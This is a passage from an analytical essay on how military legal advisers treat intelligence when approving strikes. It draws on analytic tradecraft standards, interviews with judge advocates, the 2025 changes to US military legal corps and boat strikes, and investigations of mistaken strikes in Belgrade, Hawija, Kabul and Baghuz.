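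Asking about other explanations helps counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports an existing belief. Voss recommends working out which other identifications would fit the evidence, then collecting intelligence that would support or rule them out. Suppose the analysts have noticed vans outside the harbour building and groups of young people in matching overalls. The young people could be sailors or apprentices. The adviser only needs to find out whether an analyst has tried to determine which.

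Finally, the adviser can ask what the staff would expect to see if the description were wrong. If the navy had left, there would probably be no guards and no naval radio traffic, and a new tenant might have a website. An analyst can say whether anyone has looked for these signs. Sometimes nobody has, and for good reason, because every force wants more intelligence than it can collect. Voss expects many requests to go unmet in a large war. Commanders' formal lists of what they most need to know rarely include civilian objects, so collectors look at those objects less. However, an internet search takes no satellite time, and planners with weeks to spare have little excuse for skipping it.

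### What each kind of intelligence leaves out

An adviser who knows the typical weaknesses of each kind of source can tell whether the evidence in a folder can be used to answer the legal question. In this case the question is who uses the building, and much excellent intelligence is irrelevant to that.

Imagery gives only an outside view of a single moment and cannot show why something moved. Voss adds that its quality varies, so an analyst may be unable to tell a missile support vehicle from a large civilian van. Video covers a longer period, but only the area where the camera is pointed.

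Signals intelligence includes intercepted conversations and emissions from equipment such as radars. An intercepted conversation can reveal intentions, but only as the speaker understands them. If a naval officer on the telephone mentions "the headquarters by the harbour", he may mean the new headquarters or be using an old name. Emissions can help identify and locate a military radar. Emissions from inside the building would be strong evidence against the college theory, but those from a ship moored nearby would be much less useful.

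Human sources are valuable here because they can describe what goes on indoors, but analysts have to assess whether a source is credible. Voss cites the unreliable informants behind the American claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An honest source's information can also be out of date, as when a cleaner describes the officers she saw while working for the navy seven years ago.

Publicly available information is easy to get and often recent, but an enemy can plant it. In principle, a navy could put up a website for a fake college to protect its headquarters. If an adviser finds a college website for a proposed target, that is a reason to ask for more checks, but it doesn't prove that the target is civilian.

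Voss recommends checking an identification with a different kind of intelligence from the kind that produced it, because each kind has different weaknesses. Ten more photographs would share the limits of the first, so a credible recent report from someone who has been inside, or a week of monitoring for naval signals, would add more.

### What analysts owe the people who use their work

American advisers who ask these questions are asking for things that analysts are already supposed to provide. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence updated in December 2022, sets standards for analysis across the US intelligence agencies. Voss reproduces its nine rules of analytic tradecraft. They require analysts to

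- describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods,
- express and explain the uncertainty in their major judgments,
- separate the underlying information from their own assumptions,
- analyse alternatives, and
- explain how a judgment has changed or why it has stayed the same.

The other four rules deal with relevance, clear argument, accuracy and visual presentation. An adviser who asks for sources, confidence and alternatives is therefore not accusing anybody of bad work. The rule on explaining changes is especially useful for old records, because it entitles the reader to know whether anyone has reviewed the nine-year-old judgment or only copied it.

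The answers are easy to misread because analysts use ordinary words in technical ways. Under the directive, terms such as "likely" describe how probable something is, while "high confidence" or "low confidence" describes how far the analyst trusts the judgment. An analyst might think it likely that the navy still uses the building but have low confidence because the evidence is old. Voss notes that analysts sometimes mix up the two scales and that "likely" can mean a 55 percent probability. If a force attacked twenty buildings that were each 55 percent likely to be headquarters, it should expect about nine of them to be something else.

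Commanders use their own terms, such as being "reasonably certain" that a target is military. In its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, the Department of Defense acknowledged that operations and intelligence staff use different standards for certainty and that it needed to standardize the terms. It has since cut the teams that work on civilian harm. A lawyer who hears "likely" and writes an opinion that assumes "reasonably certain" has unknowingly overstated the evidence. It is safer to ask for the percentage range, the confidence level and the reasons for both.

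Two mental shortcuts make these questions worth asking even when the analysts are competent. The intelligence scholar Richards Heuer, whose work Voss summarizes, found that people tend to either accept or reject evidence of uncertain accuracy completely. So "probably a headquarters" becomes "a headquarters" as it passes from one document to the next. Analysts also tend not to lower their confidence when information is missing. After nine years without a report on the harbour building, everyone should be less sure of the entry, but people rarely notice missing evidence. Knowing about these biases is not enough to overcome them, which is a good reason to ask the same questions about every planned target.

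In its defence authorization act for 2023, Congress ordered the intelligence agencies to provide yearly training on the standards for five years. Voss presumes it did so because analysts were not applying them well. Other countries may have no equivalent standards. Voss cites a RAND Corporation study of the 2017 battle for Raqqa, which judged that the United States' Syrian partners probably collected intelligence less rigorously than American forces did, and that relying on their intelligence could expose American forces to error or manipulation.

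An intelligence officer could also argue that a database entry such as "function: naval headquarters" is data, not an analytic product, and that the directive therefore does not apply to it. That may be right, but it should worry the adviser, because it would mean that nobody has yet made the assessment that the legal opinion needs.

### When the adviser should hold back an opinion

The passages on the staff judge advocate in the American targeting manual contain no standard for which answers are good enough. The following test is an attempt to apply Voss's questions and the duty to verify to a case in which planners have weeks to prepare a strike on the harbour building.

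| Question | Answer that supports an opinion | Answer that should hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| How recent is the newest evidence of who uses the building? | Days or weeks old | Nine years old, or nobody knows |
| What does the description rest on? | Recent naval signals from inside the building and a credible human source | The old entry and documents that repeat it |
| How confident is the analyst, and why? | High confidence, with the sources and gaps explained | High confidence because the entry has never changed |
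| What else could the building be? | The analyst considered a civilian tenant and can explain the evidence against one | Nobody has considered another use |
| What could prove the description wrong? | The staff looked for signs that the navy had left and found none | A simple search might show it, and nobody has searched |

The answers about age and sources matter most. If the newest evidence of use is nine years old and nobody has checked since, the adviser should not say that the force may attack, whatever the other answers are. An analyst's confidence cannot make up for this, because it is based on the same entry. Moderate confidence need not stop the process if the evidence is recent and the staff have done what they feasibly could. The remaining uncertainty is then for the commander to weigh.

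When a legal adviser withholds an opinion, the commander still decides whether to attack. The adviser tells the commander that the law permits an attack on a naval headquarters, that nobody has established that this building is still one, and that a particular check could settle the question. The commander can order the check or go ahead against the advice. The adviser could instead give a conditional opinion, "lawful if the navy still uses it", which is sometimes the best available answer when troops are under fire. It is a poor substitute for a planned strike, because the condition can easily get lost before it reaches the commander and the staff have time to check whether it is true.

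Two of the answers, the date of the newest evidence of use and the sources behind it, would fit on one line of the short brief that staff already prepare. This would limit the extra work, which matters because headquarters at war may process hundreds of targets, and the Joint Chiefs limit vetting to save analysts' time. If an analyst cannot fill in that line, the target needs more time than the others.

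### Assessments produced by software

Public doctrine gives little guidance to a legal adviser who receives an assessment from a machine. In their 2018 appendix on automation, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise" and insist that targeteers still understand the basics of targeting, but this warning is for the people who operate the software. They do not mention automation in the legal appendix, which comes directly before it. NATO listed new material on cyberspace among the changes in its 2021 edition, but nothing on artificial intelligence. Voss, writing in 2025, does not extend the questions to software either.

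Most of the questions also apply easily to a program's output. Directive 203 already requires analysts to describe the quality of their data and methods, and a program is one such method. On a fair reading, an analyst who passes on a program's output should be able to say what data went into it, how old the data are and how often the program makes mistakes on this kind of target.

A program's confidence is harder to interpret than a human analyst's. When an analyst reports high confidence, the adviser can ask for the reasons. A program might give the harbour building a score of 0.9, which could be a tested probability, a ranking against other candidates, or a measure of how closely the building resembles earlier targets. An adviser who takes it for a 90 percent chance that the navy is inside may be badly wrong. It would be more useful to ask which piece of data led the program to place the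 navy there. If it was the nine-year-old entry, the adviser should hold back the opinion, just as if a person had copied the entry.

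## What military lawyers say about their own practice

Nothing in the published doctrine stops a legal adviser from asking who uses the harbour building now. Advisers work in secret, so the best public evidence of whether they do ask comes from researchers' interviews with them. These suggest that some advisers ask, but that this depends more on the adviser's personality and the commander's habits than on any rule.

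### The interviews

Craig Jones, the geographer who traced how lawyers entered air targeting, has the larger sample. His doctoral thesis, *The war lawyers*, drew on more than 50 interviews with lawyers and operators involved in American and Israeli targeting. He had done more than 60 by the time he wrote for the Lieber Institute in 2021. In an essay published by ISRF (2021), a social research foundation, he recalls meeting lawyers over several years on military bases, in cafes and in their homes and gardens. He concludes that military lawyers use the law to permit and sometimes extend violence, as well as to limit it. Jones is also a critic of the wars he studies, and his politics may have influenced which stories he chose to publish.

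*Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (Dickinson, 2010) draws on interviews with twenty judge advocates, most of whom had served in Iraq or Afghanistan in the previous five years. Dickinson held many of the interviews at the Army's law school in Virginia, with the school's permission. Most of the lawyers had about eight years' service and had returned to the school for further training. They recommended several others to interview (snowball sampling). Dickinson identifies the interviewees only by number and dates most of the interviews she cites to October 2007.

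Her sample is unlikely to include lawyers who resigned because commanders ignored hard questions, since someone who is back at the Army's school after eight years has decided to stay in the Army. She also studied how far armed forces comply with international law, which is a broader subject than how lawyers treat intelligence, so Jones's interviews are more useful here.

### Who answers for the strike

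In *Inside the Kill Chain*, an interview in the magazine *Cabinet* (Levin and Jones 2024), Jones describes asking lawyers and commanders who is responsible for a targeting operation. The lawyers said that they advise and the commander decides, which is also the formal position. But of the ten American commanders he asked, eight said the lawyer was responsible and two said the responsibility was shared. Ten commanders are too few to support a percentage, though Jones says a colleague who asked the same question got the same answer.

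This misunderstanding affects whether facts get checked, as well as who gets blamed. A commander who believes the lawyer is responsible for the strike on the harbour building will probably assume that the lawyer has checked what the building is, while the lawyer assumes that the analysts have. Everyone can then feel sure that somebody checked, although nobody has done so since the analyst wrote the entry nine years ago.

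Jones heard similar disagreements about past mistakes. In another interview, The Polis Project's *The military kill chain is an accelerated model of bureaucratic death* (2021), he says senior officers tended to blame inexperienced juniors, while the juniors blamed their superiors for giving them the wrong orders or intelligence.

He also paraphrases how lawyers phrase their advice: they tell the commander that it is lawful to kill this person "given what we know". That condition is easy to leave out. A newspaper article about Israel's bombing of Gaza in 2008–09, which first drew Jones to the subject, described legal advisers authorizing each target by ticking a box on an electronic page, which leaves no room to state the condition.

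### Why advisers accept the intelligence

The most respectable reason for lawyers to defer is that analysts have expertise they lack. A lawyer who doubts an analyst's reading of a radar signal usually cannot show what is wrong with it. Voss observes that people seldom discuss the relationship between intelligence and the law, so lawyers have had few places to learn about it. In *Training Army Judge Advocates to Advise Commanders as Operational Law Attorneys*, DiMeglio (2013) writes that advising on a target requires an understanding of the military's intelligence capabilities as well as the law. DiMeglio headed the department at the Army's law school that teaches the law of military operations.

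Daniel Reisner, who once headed the international law branch of the Israeli military's legal corps, told Jones about a time he tried to fill a gap in the intelligence without that knowledge. In the early 2000s, officers called him into a room where they were deciding whether to kill members of Hamas who were reportedly interrogating an Israeli informant. The officers had little intelligence, had to act quickly and did not know who was in the buildings next door. Reisner told them that he only gave advice. He then said that there was no washing on the lines outside, although it was summer and Arabs dry their clothes outdoors, and suggested that nobody was inside. According to Jones, Reisner more or less approved the operation.

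Jones calls this reasoning spurious, and Levin, who was interviewing him, suggested that it might not have been washing day. The story is a good argument for leaving analysis to analysts. But Reisner could have asked, without any expertise, whether anyone had watched the doors that day, and he might have gotten a real answer.

The interviews give less support to another explanation for deference, secrecy. Advisers now have wide access to classified material, though they may not see everything that bears on a target. Jones describes staff at sites thousands of miles apart, each with different technology and a different view of the same operation. A lawyer cleared to read every document about the harbour building may therefore not know that another office has a photograph of the college's sign.

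Rank gives lawyers a personal reason to go along with commanders. Cohen (2025), whom the Army was sending through law school at the time, writes that commanders have disproportionate influence over their lawyers' careers through officer evaluations. Commanders facing hard decisions often ask their lawyers to get them to a "yes" at all costs. Cohen's argument is about incentives and does not measure how often lawyers give in. Rank can also lead soldiers to defer to lawyers. Jones thinks that soldiers of eighteen or twenty-five find it easier to silence their misgivings when an experienced lawyer who outranks them has reviewed the strike.

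Interviewees seem to have talked most openly about lack of time as a reason for deferring. In his thesis, Jones found that lawyers' part in time-sensitive targeting was "extremely limited and sometimes non-existent". Some told him that a pager or telephone woke them in the night and they had to decide in seconds. Others were at the gym or across the base when the decision came up, or had to choose between several operations at once. At the American air operations centre in Qatar, the military moved the lawyers' sleeping quarters closer to the operations floor for this reason.

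DiMeglio's training example shows how little information a legal adviser may have. A battalion commander telephones a brigade's lawyer late at night. A drone is filming three people with shovels at the side of a road. Insurgents bury bombs in the area, but villagers also dig irrigation ditches there at night to avoid the insurgents. The diggers will probably leave within minutes. The commander is "reasonably certain" about what the pictures show and wants to know whether he may fire artillery.

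DiMeglio thinks a lawyer could reasonably advise either for or against an attack on these facts. A force at war may attack people who are planting bombs to kill its soldiers, so the main difficulty is the factual question of whether these three are doing so. The commander's certainty does not help much with that. Nobody disputes that the pictures show people digging, but a lawyer with one minute could ask whether anyone has seen them put something in the hole.

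With planned strikes, the problem is instead repetition. Lawyers at the centre in Qatar often told Jones that the work was like "groundhog day", and one adviser said he had advised on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan alone. It is hard to stay as suspicious after reading so many folders, especially when the earlier ones seemed fine.

Lawyers also want to remain useful to the commander. Many advisers stressed to Jones that they had to fit in with the staff, and that their involvement depended partly on this. A lawyer whose questions annoy everyone may be left out of the next discussion. Some commanders keep the lawyer beside them day and night, while others prefer to telephone.

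The history of the profession adds to this pressure. After Vietnam, many American commanders believed that legal limits had helped lose the war. Jones says that military lawyers promoted the term "operational law" partly to distance their work from international law and its reputation for restraint. They taught commanders what the law allowed as well as what it prohibited, and they won a place in operations by being helpful. Telling a commander that a headquarters is a lawful target fits that role, but an adviser who holds up a strike to ask about a nine-year-old entry can look like the kind of lawyer that commanders used to exclude.

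### Advisers who asked for more

Some advisers do question the facts, like the one who opposed the convoy strike in Afghanistan. Some of Jones's interviewees requested more intelligence themselves, and he says a lawyer can also advise the commander to wait for more.

Lawyers who join early have more chances to do this. Montgomery attended one of the first meetings of the Kosovo Planning Group in July 1998, about eight months before NATO started bombing. The group refined and discussed sets of targets along with each possible course of action. DiMeglio recommends this kind of involvement because legal problems are not always obvious, and a lawyer who only reviews finished plans will miss some. But a lawyer who works with the planners for eight months will probably come to share their assumptions, including those about what each building is used for.

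Military lawyers have also opposed powerful people on points of law. In 2003 several of the armed services' top lawyers objected to the harsh interrogation of detainees, and the Air Force's deputy judge advocate general was among the first to put the objections in writing. But they were arguing about law and policy, their own field, and telling an intelligence officer that a target description needs more work takes a different kind of confidence.

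On 13 February 1991, American bombs destroyed the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad and killed at least 408 civilians. The Air Force's chief of staff at the time later said that the United States had believed, from satellite data, that the shelter was a military command centre. To find out what more could have been done, Jones asked people involved in the operation whether another 24 hours of surveillance would have been enough, or whether someone could have gone to see who went in and out. He thinks the law should concentrate on what a commander should have known. A lawyer could ask Jones's questions before a strike.

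### What interviews leave out

Nobody can calculate from these interviews how often lawyers defer. A researcher would need to know how many target descriptions were doubtful, how many of those a lawyer questioned, and what happened next. The records with this information are classified, including those of strikes that never took place because a lawyer questioned the target description. Public evidence therefore probably understates how often lawyers prevent mistakes.

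Memory also distorts lawyers' accounts, because people remember dramatic cases, such as the convoy in Afghanistan, better than an ordinary afternoon on which they approved twelve folders. Lawyers have reasons to present themselves well, too, and may be reluctant to admit that they approved a strike that killed the wrong people.

More seriously, advisers often do not find out when they have accepted a false description. If a force destroys the trade college and nobody investigates, the adviser will remember the attack as a lawful strike on a naval headquarters. Jones's interviewees seem to have been sincere when they said they were confident about the facts of planned targets, but they could only have learned of errors that somebody later discovered. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher knows the right answer, but they are less realistic.

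All of Jones's relevant interviews also predate 2025, when the American government started to change its military legal corps.

### The dismissals of 2025

In early 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, known as judge advocates general. The Navy's had retired early, and an acting successor held the post. According to *Safeguarding the Role of America’s Military Lawyers* (West, 2026), Hegseth said the officers he dismissed had been "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". West wrote the paper for Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that opposes the changes.

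The new top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force are two-star generals from the National Guard, one rank below their predecessors. Congress raised these posts from two stars to three in 2008, after complaints that two-star lawyers sat against the wall in important meetings or could not get in. The defence authorization act for 2017 removed the requirement, but the services kept appointing three-star officers until 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* reported that the Air Force post stayed empty for at least nine months.

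The top service lawyers recruit, train and equip the roughly 5,000 military lawyers on active duty, but they do not review targets. *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that they belong to the administrative chain of command and give no operational advice to commanders in the field. A commander planning a strike takes advice from the lawyers on the command's own staff, so removing the top lawyers did not remove anyone from a targeting cell.

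The dismissal could still change how those lawyers behave. By Cohen's argument about careers, a junior adviser who reads that the Army's top lawyer lost the job for being a roadblock has a new reason not to become one. The effect is plausible, but nobody has published interviews that measure it. An adviser who wants to avoid trouble might be especially tempted to drop questions about facts, since the adviser can always say that the facts were someone else's responsibility.

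The government has also given military lawyers other work. In August 2025 Hegseth authorized up to 600 of them to serve as temporary immigration judges for renewable six-month terms. If all 600 came from the active-duty force, they would make up about one in eight of its lawyers. The Pentagon has lent dozens more to civilian prosecutors' offices, where one lawyer in Minnesota received nearly 130 cases in a month. West argues that these assignments are illegal and weaken the military's readiness. They could also leave the remaining advisers with more target folders to review and less time for each.

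The government responds that commanders still receive independent advice. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, promised the Senate before his confirmation to respect military lawyers' freedom to advise "free from inappropriate influence and reprisal". Earl Matthews, the Pentagon's general counsel, made a similar commitment about the services' top lawyers. Federal law already forbids Defense Department officials to interfere with those officers' independent advice. Both men needed the Senate's votes when they made these promises, though Caine added that he had relied on military lawyers throughout his career. Congress added a protection in the defence authorization act for 2026, which requires the secretary to explain the removal of a top service lawyer to Congress within five days.

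Critics doubt that promises are enough. Former and retired judge advocates wrote in Just Security that the need for military lawyers, and the challenges they face, are greater than ever. Caine has distinguished what the military can do from what it should do, and has said that the second question is not the military's business. According to another essay in Just Security, that distinction is a starting point, but legality is part of what the military can do, so commanders cannot leave it to politicians. Factual questions also belong with what the military can do, because whether it can attack a building depends partly on whether the building is a headquarters.

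### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025, US forces attacked a boat that the government said was carrying drugs for Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan criminal network. It was the first of many strikes on alleged drug boats. In October the administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Many legal experts dispute that claim.

For a legal adviser, these strikes differ from the one on the harbour building. Everyone agrees that a naval headquarters is a lawful target, and the only doubt is whether the building is one. With the boats, officials far above the adviser decided that members of a drug network belong in the same category as enemy fighters. A retired senior Air Force lawyer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that military lawyers would have "very little input" into whether a terrorist designation is legitimate, which he considers a policy question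 for the administration, with the Justice Department closely involved. Officials have therefore answered the hardest question before the adviser on the operation sees any intelligence about a particular boat.

Less is public about how US forces identify the boats and the people on them. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of the House Armed Services Committee, said after a classified briefing in late October 2025 that Pentagon officials had told lawmakers the military did not need to identify the individuals on board and needed only to show that the boat was connected to a designated group or an affiliate. This is an opponent's summary of a closed meeting, and it does not specify how strong the connection must be.

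If her account is right, an adviser can still ask useful questions, such as how recent the evidence of the connection is and whether it comes from more than one source. But the standard makes some important facts irrelevant. For example, a boat could carry both a senior member of the network and a fisherman whom smugglers paid to steer for one night, and the standard would not require anyone to tell them apart.

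Identification and the existence of an armed conflict are separate issues, though people often argue about them as one. If there is an armed conflict, the force must still do everything feasible to verify that this boat and these people are lawful targets, and a weak identification standard could breach that duty. If there is none, even perfect identification would not make the strikes lawful, because human rights law then applies and allows killing only in exceptional circumstances and as a last resort. An adviser's confidence about who is on board therefore matters only if the government is right that there is an armed conflict.

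The first strike also led to a dispute about legal advice in the operations room. Two men survived and climbed onto the overturned hull while an American aircraft filmed them. According to The Intercept (2025), they drifted for about 45 minutes while Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, asked his top legal adviser whether US forces could lawfully attack them again. US forces did attack again, and both men died. The law of war protects shipwrecked people who are not fighting, and six witnesses who saw the video told The Intercept that the men were shipwrecked, helpless or clearly in distress.

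Nobody outside the government knows exactly what the adviser said. According to an anonymous lawmaker who spoke to The Intercept, Bradley said in a classified briefing that the adviser had considered a second strike lawful. Bradley, who had to defend the decision, or the lawmaker could have left out any condition the adviser attached to her answer.

Fox News' *Did a military lawyer witness the Venezuela 'double tap' boat strike?* cites an ABC News report that a military lawyer was present when Bradley authorized the second strike. Experts told Fox that a military lawyer is normally in the operations centre during American counterterrorism missions. A former operational adviser asked in Lawfare whether government lawyers had been available and effective before the first strike. The Fox article partly answers whether they were available, but not whether they were effective.

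The usual reasons for deferring to intelligence staff were weak by then. The commander had time to ask for advice, and anyone watching the video could see two men clinging to a wreck without an analyst's help. But the adviser could not tell from the video whether the men were enemy fighters, and officials in Washington had already provided the premise that they were.

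## What investigations of mistaken strikes found, 1999 to 2021

Legal advisers seldom find out that they accepted a false target description, so their accounts are a poor guide to how this happens. Investigators of a mistaken strike already know that something in the description was false and can trace the error to its source.

American forces and their allies made different mistakes in three well-known strikes. In Belgrade in 1999, they mistook another building for the one used by the organisation they meant to hit. At Hawija in Iraq in 2015, they hit the bomb factory they were targeting but did not know who lived around it. In Kabul in 2021, they mistook an aid worker for a terrorist.

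### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American bomber attacked the Chinese embassy in New Belgrade. The mission's planners believed the building was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency involved in buying military equipment. About fifty people were inside. The attack killed three Chinese journalists, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999).

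Pickering (1999), in *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, gave the Chinese government the American explanation on 17 June. Tenet (1999), the CIA director, gave a House committee a fuller version in July. His *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* traced the error to mid-April. Intelligence officers had the directorate's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the air force needed exact coordinates. An officer consulted three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997, but none showed the directorate. The officer then estimated its position with intersection and resection, methods soldiers learn for locating distant points on a map. These give only an approximate position, which is too imprecise for bombing an office in a city. The officer settled on a building about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

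Several later checks could have caught the mistake. Staff searched databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected places near the coordinates, but the databases still listed the Chinese embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. American officials had visited the new embassy, and some CIA and Pentagon employees knew where it was, but nobody consulted them. A 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address, but nobody copied it into the databases. Tenet said the databases existed to catalogue targets, so foreign embassies received little attention.

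Reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff checked the coordinates on the target sheet against those an analyst had entered in the database. Both contained the same mistake, so the check could not reveal it. Tenet called the process circular. The CIA had also reviewed the target at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found the building, and the location "took on the mantle of fact". The package that went to the military contained no warning about the location.

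The CIA had little practice at selecting targets. The directorate was the only one it chose in the campaign, the Los Angeles Times reported, and the agency had no written procedures.

Hamre (1999), then deputy secretary of defense, reported in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* that once the package reached the Pentagon, senior officers asked whether the target was legitimate, how it related to the war's goals and how much unintended damage an attack might do. They did not normally ask whether the coordinates were right. Hamre believed they would have questioned the location if the target folder had shown how the analyst determined it. He may be right, but the people at the three CIA meetings could have asked about the method and did not.

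### One officer's doubts, and the missing lawyer

One intelligence officer questioned whether the building was the directorate. Targeting was not his job, and he learned of the proposed target by chance, but he remembered seeing information that the directorate was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target and told him so. He found supporting evidence that evening but left for a training course without passing it on. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he was surprised to learn that the building was on the list for that night. He reached a second officer in Naples, but the aircraft was already on its way.

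The people in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. Recollections of the call differ, but if theirs is accurate, a doubt about whether this was the right building became a much smaller doubt about which of the directorate's buildings it was. Julian Dixon, the senior Democrat on the House committee, pointed out that even if the officer had stopped the bombing, that would not have shown that the system worked.

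Neither Tenet nor Hamre mentions a lawyer in his prepared statement. A legal review very probably took place, because a lawyer at European Command reviewed all the fixed targets in the campaign, and targets inside Belgrade also went to the Pentagon for approval. The lawyer at European Command could call up pictures of each target, a description of its function and notes on possible harm to civilians. The description of the directorate was accurate, and the pictures showed no flags or seals. A lawyer who asked what the directorate did for the Yugoslav army would have received a true answer and could properly have concluded that its headquarters was a lawful target.

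The error in Belgrade was in the target's location, whereas at the harbour the location is right and the function is out of date. Asking for the date of the newest evidence might not have exposed the Belgrade error, since the CIA had worked up the target only weeks earlier. The useful question was how anyone knew that the directorate was in this particular building. Asking it requires no skill in map-reading, and the honest answer would have been that an officer had estimated the position from maps that did not show the directorate.

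To prevent similar mistakes, Tenet promised faster database updates and said agencies would report whenever a foreign embassy moved. Hamre suggested that target folders describe how analysts had located the target, with higher standards for city offices than for oil refineries. His proposal would also help legal advisers, but neither official proposed a new role for lawyers in checking locations.

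### The tribunal committee's reasoning

The committee that advised the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, had no doubt that the embassy was a civilian object, but it recommended against a criminal investigation. It thought the aircrew bore no responsibility for having been given the wrong target, and that it was inappropriate to try to hold senior leaders criminally responsible "because they were provided with wrong information by officials of another agency". According to Amnesty International (2000), the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, told the UN Security Council on 2 June 2000 that she had accepted the committee's advice not to investigate the bombing campaign.

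Legal advisers could make the same argument, since they also depend on other people's information. The conclusion about the leaders is reasonable on the question of criminal guilt, because the law judges commanders on what they could reasonably have known at the time. But the committee did not ask whether the United States had done everything feasible to verify the target, and a state can fail in that duty without any of its officers committing a crime. The United States accepted responsibility and agreed to pay China $28 million, plus $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The CIA dismissed one intelligence officer and reprimanded six senior managers.

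As a general rule, the committee's reasoning would have the odd result that fewer people answer for a mistake when more agencies share the work. The aircrew can blame their commanders, and the commanders can blame the intelligence agency, but the committee's opinion on the embassy does not discuss whether anyone at the agency was criminally responsible. The reasoning also fits badly with the committee's statement that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence. Tenet admitted that the intelligence agencies had for too long neglected their databases in favour of current operations.

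The committee was poorly placed to examine any of this. It tended to assume NATO's press statements were reliable and spoke to nobody who had directed or carried out the bombing. When the prosecutor's office asked NATO about specific incidents, NATO replied in general terms. The ruling is therefore weak authority for the idea that relying on another agency is enough.

### Hawija and the borrowed estimate

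On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State car bomb factory in the industrial district of Hawija. The explosives inside blew up and devastated the surrounding streets. The American military's investigation, described in *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024), found that the strike had killed as many as 70 civilians and destroyed 111 buildings. Oona Hathaway is a professor of international law at Yale, and Azmat Khan is an investigative reporter who sued to obtain the military's records.

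The planners had expected to kill no civilians. According to their intelligence, the nearest structure of concern was a shed. The military did not know that many Iraqis who had fled the fighting and could not afford rent were living around the industrial district.

Statements to investigators show how a collateral damage estimate can come out low. The Air Force's chief of targets said that his staff had "spent hours working and reworking this target" to make the estimate "executable", meaning low enough for the strike to go ahead. He called this standard practice in the campaign. If an estimate was too high, staff would recommend weapons with a smaller blast until the number fell. A weapon's blast is fairly predictable, but the explosion of whatever is stored in a bomb factory is much harder to estimate. Investigators heard these complaints after the strike had gone wrong.

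An estimate of zero civilian harm removes most of the proportionality problem for a lawyer, because there is no expected harm to weigh. The question that mattered at Hawija was whether that estimate accounted for the explosives in the car bomb factory and the people sleeping nearby. Everyone involved in such a decision can miss that question even when they agree that the factory is a lawful target.

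The Dutch had an additional difficulty because they supplied the aircraft for a strike that the United States had vetted and planned. A coalition partner normally has its own legal adviser and a national representative with a veto, but this check is independent only in its legal judgment. If both countries use the same target folder and estimate, a Dutch lawyer who applies Dutch rules carefully will also weigh the factory against an estimate of zero deaths. The representative needs a reason to veto the strike, and the folder does not contain one. To find one, the partner would have to ask the Americans how they had arrived at the number or send its own aircraft to look at the district.

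A partner may also hesitate to ask questions because it wants to be a reliable ally, and because questions can sound like accusations when the other country has far more surveillance aircraft and analysts. But the Dutch could have asked what the estimate assumed about the explosives, even without any intelligence of their own.

According to Hathaway and Khan, the Dutch defence minister worked to suppress the findings of an investigation conducted in the months after the strike. The government set up a commission under Winnie Sorgdrager only in 2020, after the Dutch parliament asked for an independent inquiry. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's letter to parliament, *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2025), the commission's task was to establish how the strike could have caused civilian casualties and what lessons to draw from it.

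The commission, formally the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, published its report on 27 January 2025. About two months later, video that a Dutch F-16 had filmed the morning after the attack turned up, which the commission had not been able to use. It reopened its work and delivered an addendum in January 2026, with a section on the intelligence position. Film of the damage had been missing for nearly ten years, so it may also be hard to reconstruct what an adviser read on a screen before the strike.

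### Kabul and Baghuz

On 29 August 2021, during the hurried American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired on a car in Kabul as its driver, an aid worker for an American charity, was pulling into his family's home. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children of the family. The military had believed that the driver worked for ISIS-K, the local branch of the Islamic State, and was carrying explosives. The Pentagon later called the strike a "tragic mistake".

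The error in Kabul began when the people watching interpreted ordinary behaviour as signs of a plot, according to Hathaway and Khan's summary of the military's investigation. The driver loaded a package into the car "gingerly" and stopped at a Taliban checkpoint, and someone opened a gate for the car and shut it again. A bomber might do these things, but so might a man carrying something fragile through a city that the Taliban had just taken over.

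If the intelligence was right, the law was simple, because a force may attack an enemy fighter who is driving a car full of explosives. A lawyer could not have corrected the mistake by knowing the law better, but could usefully have asked whether anyone had seen something that an aid worker would be unlikely to do. Asking for alternative explanations in this way also helps with planned targets, but in Kabul there was much less time to answer, and people could have died during a delay if the car really had been a bomb.

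On 18 March 2019, Syrian forces under attack by the Islamic State in Baghuz, Syria, asked for American air support. The American ground commander authorized a strike, relying on partners on the ground who had wrongly confirmed that there were no civilians in the area. Afterwards one analyst asked on a secure chat system who had dropped the bomb, and another replied that it had hit 50 women and children.

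The unit that ordered the strike also assessed the civilian casualties. When the strike became public two years later, US Central Command said that it had killed sixteen fighters and four civilians. The military did not classify another sixty of the dead as civilians, partly because women and children in the Islamic State sometimes took up arms. Central Command concluded that the bombing was lawful and that any civilian deaths were accidental. This legal judgment depended on the number of civilians killed, which was itself disputed.

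### What 1,300 assessments contain

Famous strikes are too few to show which errors are common, so Hathaway and Khan examined the American military's assessments of reports that airstrikes had harmed civilians in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Khan had requested 1,390 of these assessments and sued the Pentagon in 2018 when it did not supply them. She received more than 1,300, totaling over 5,400 pages.

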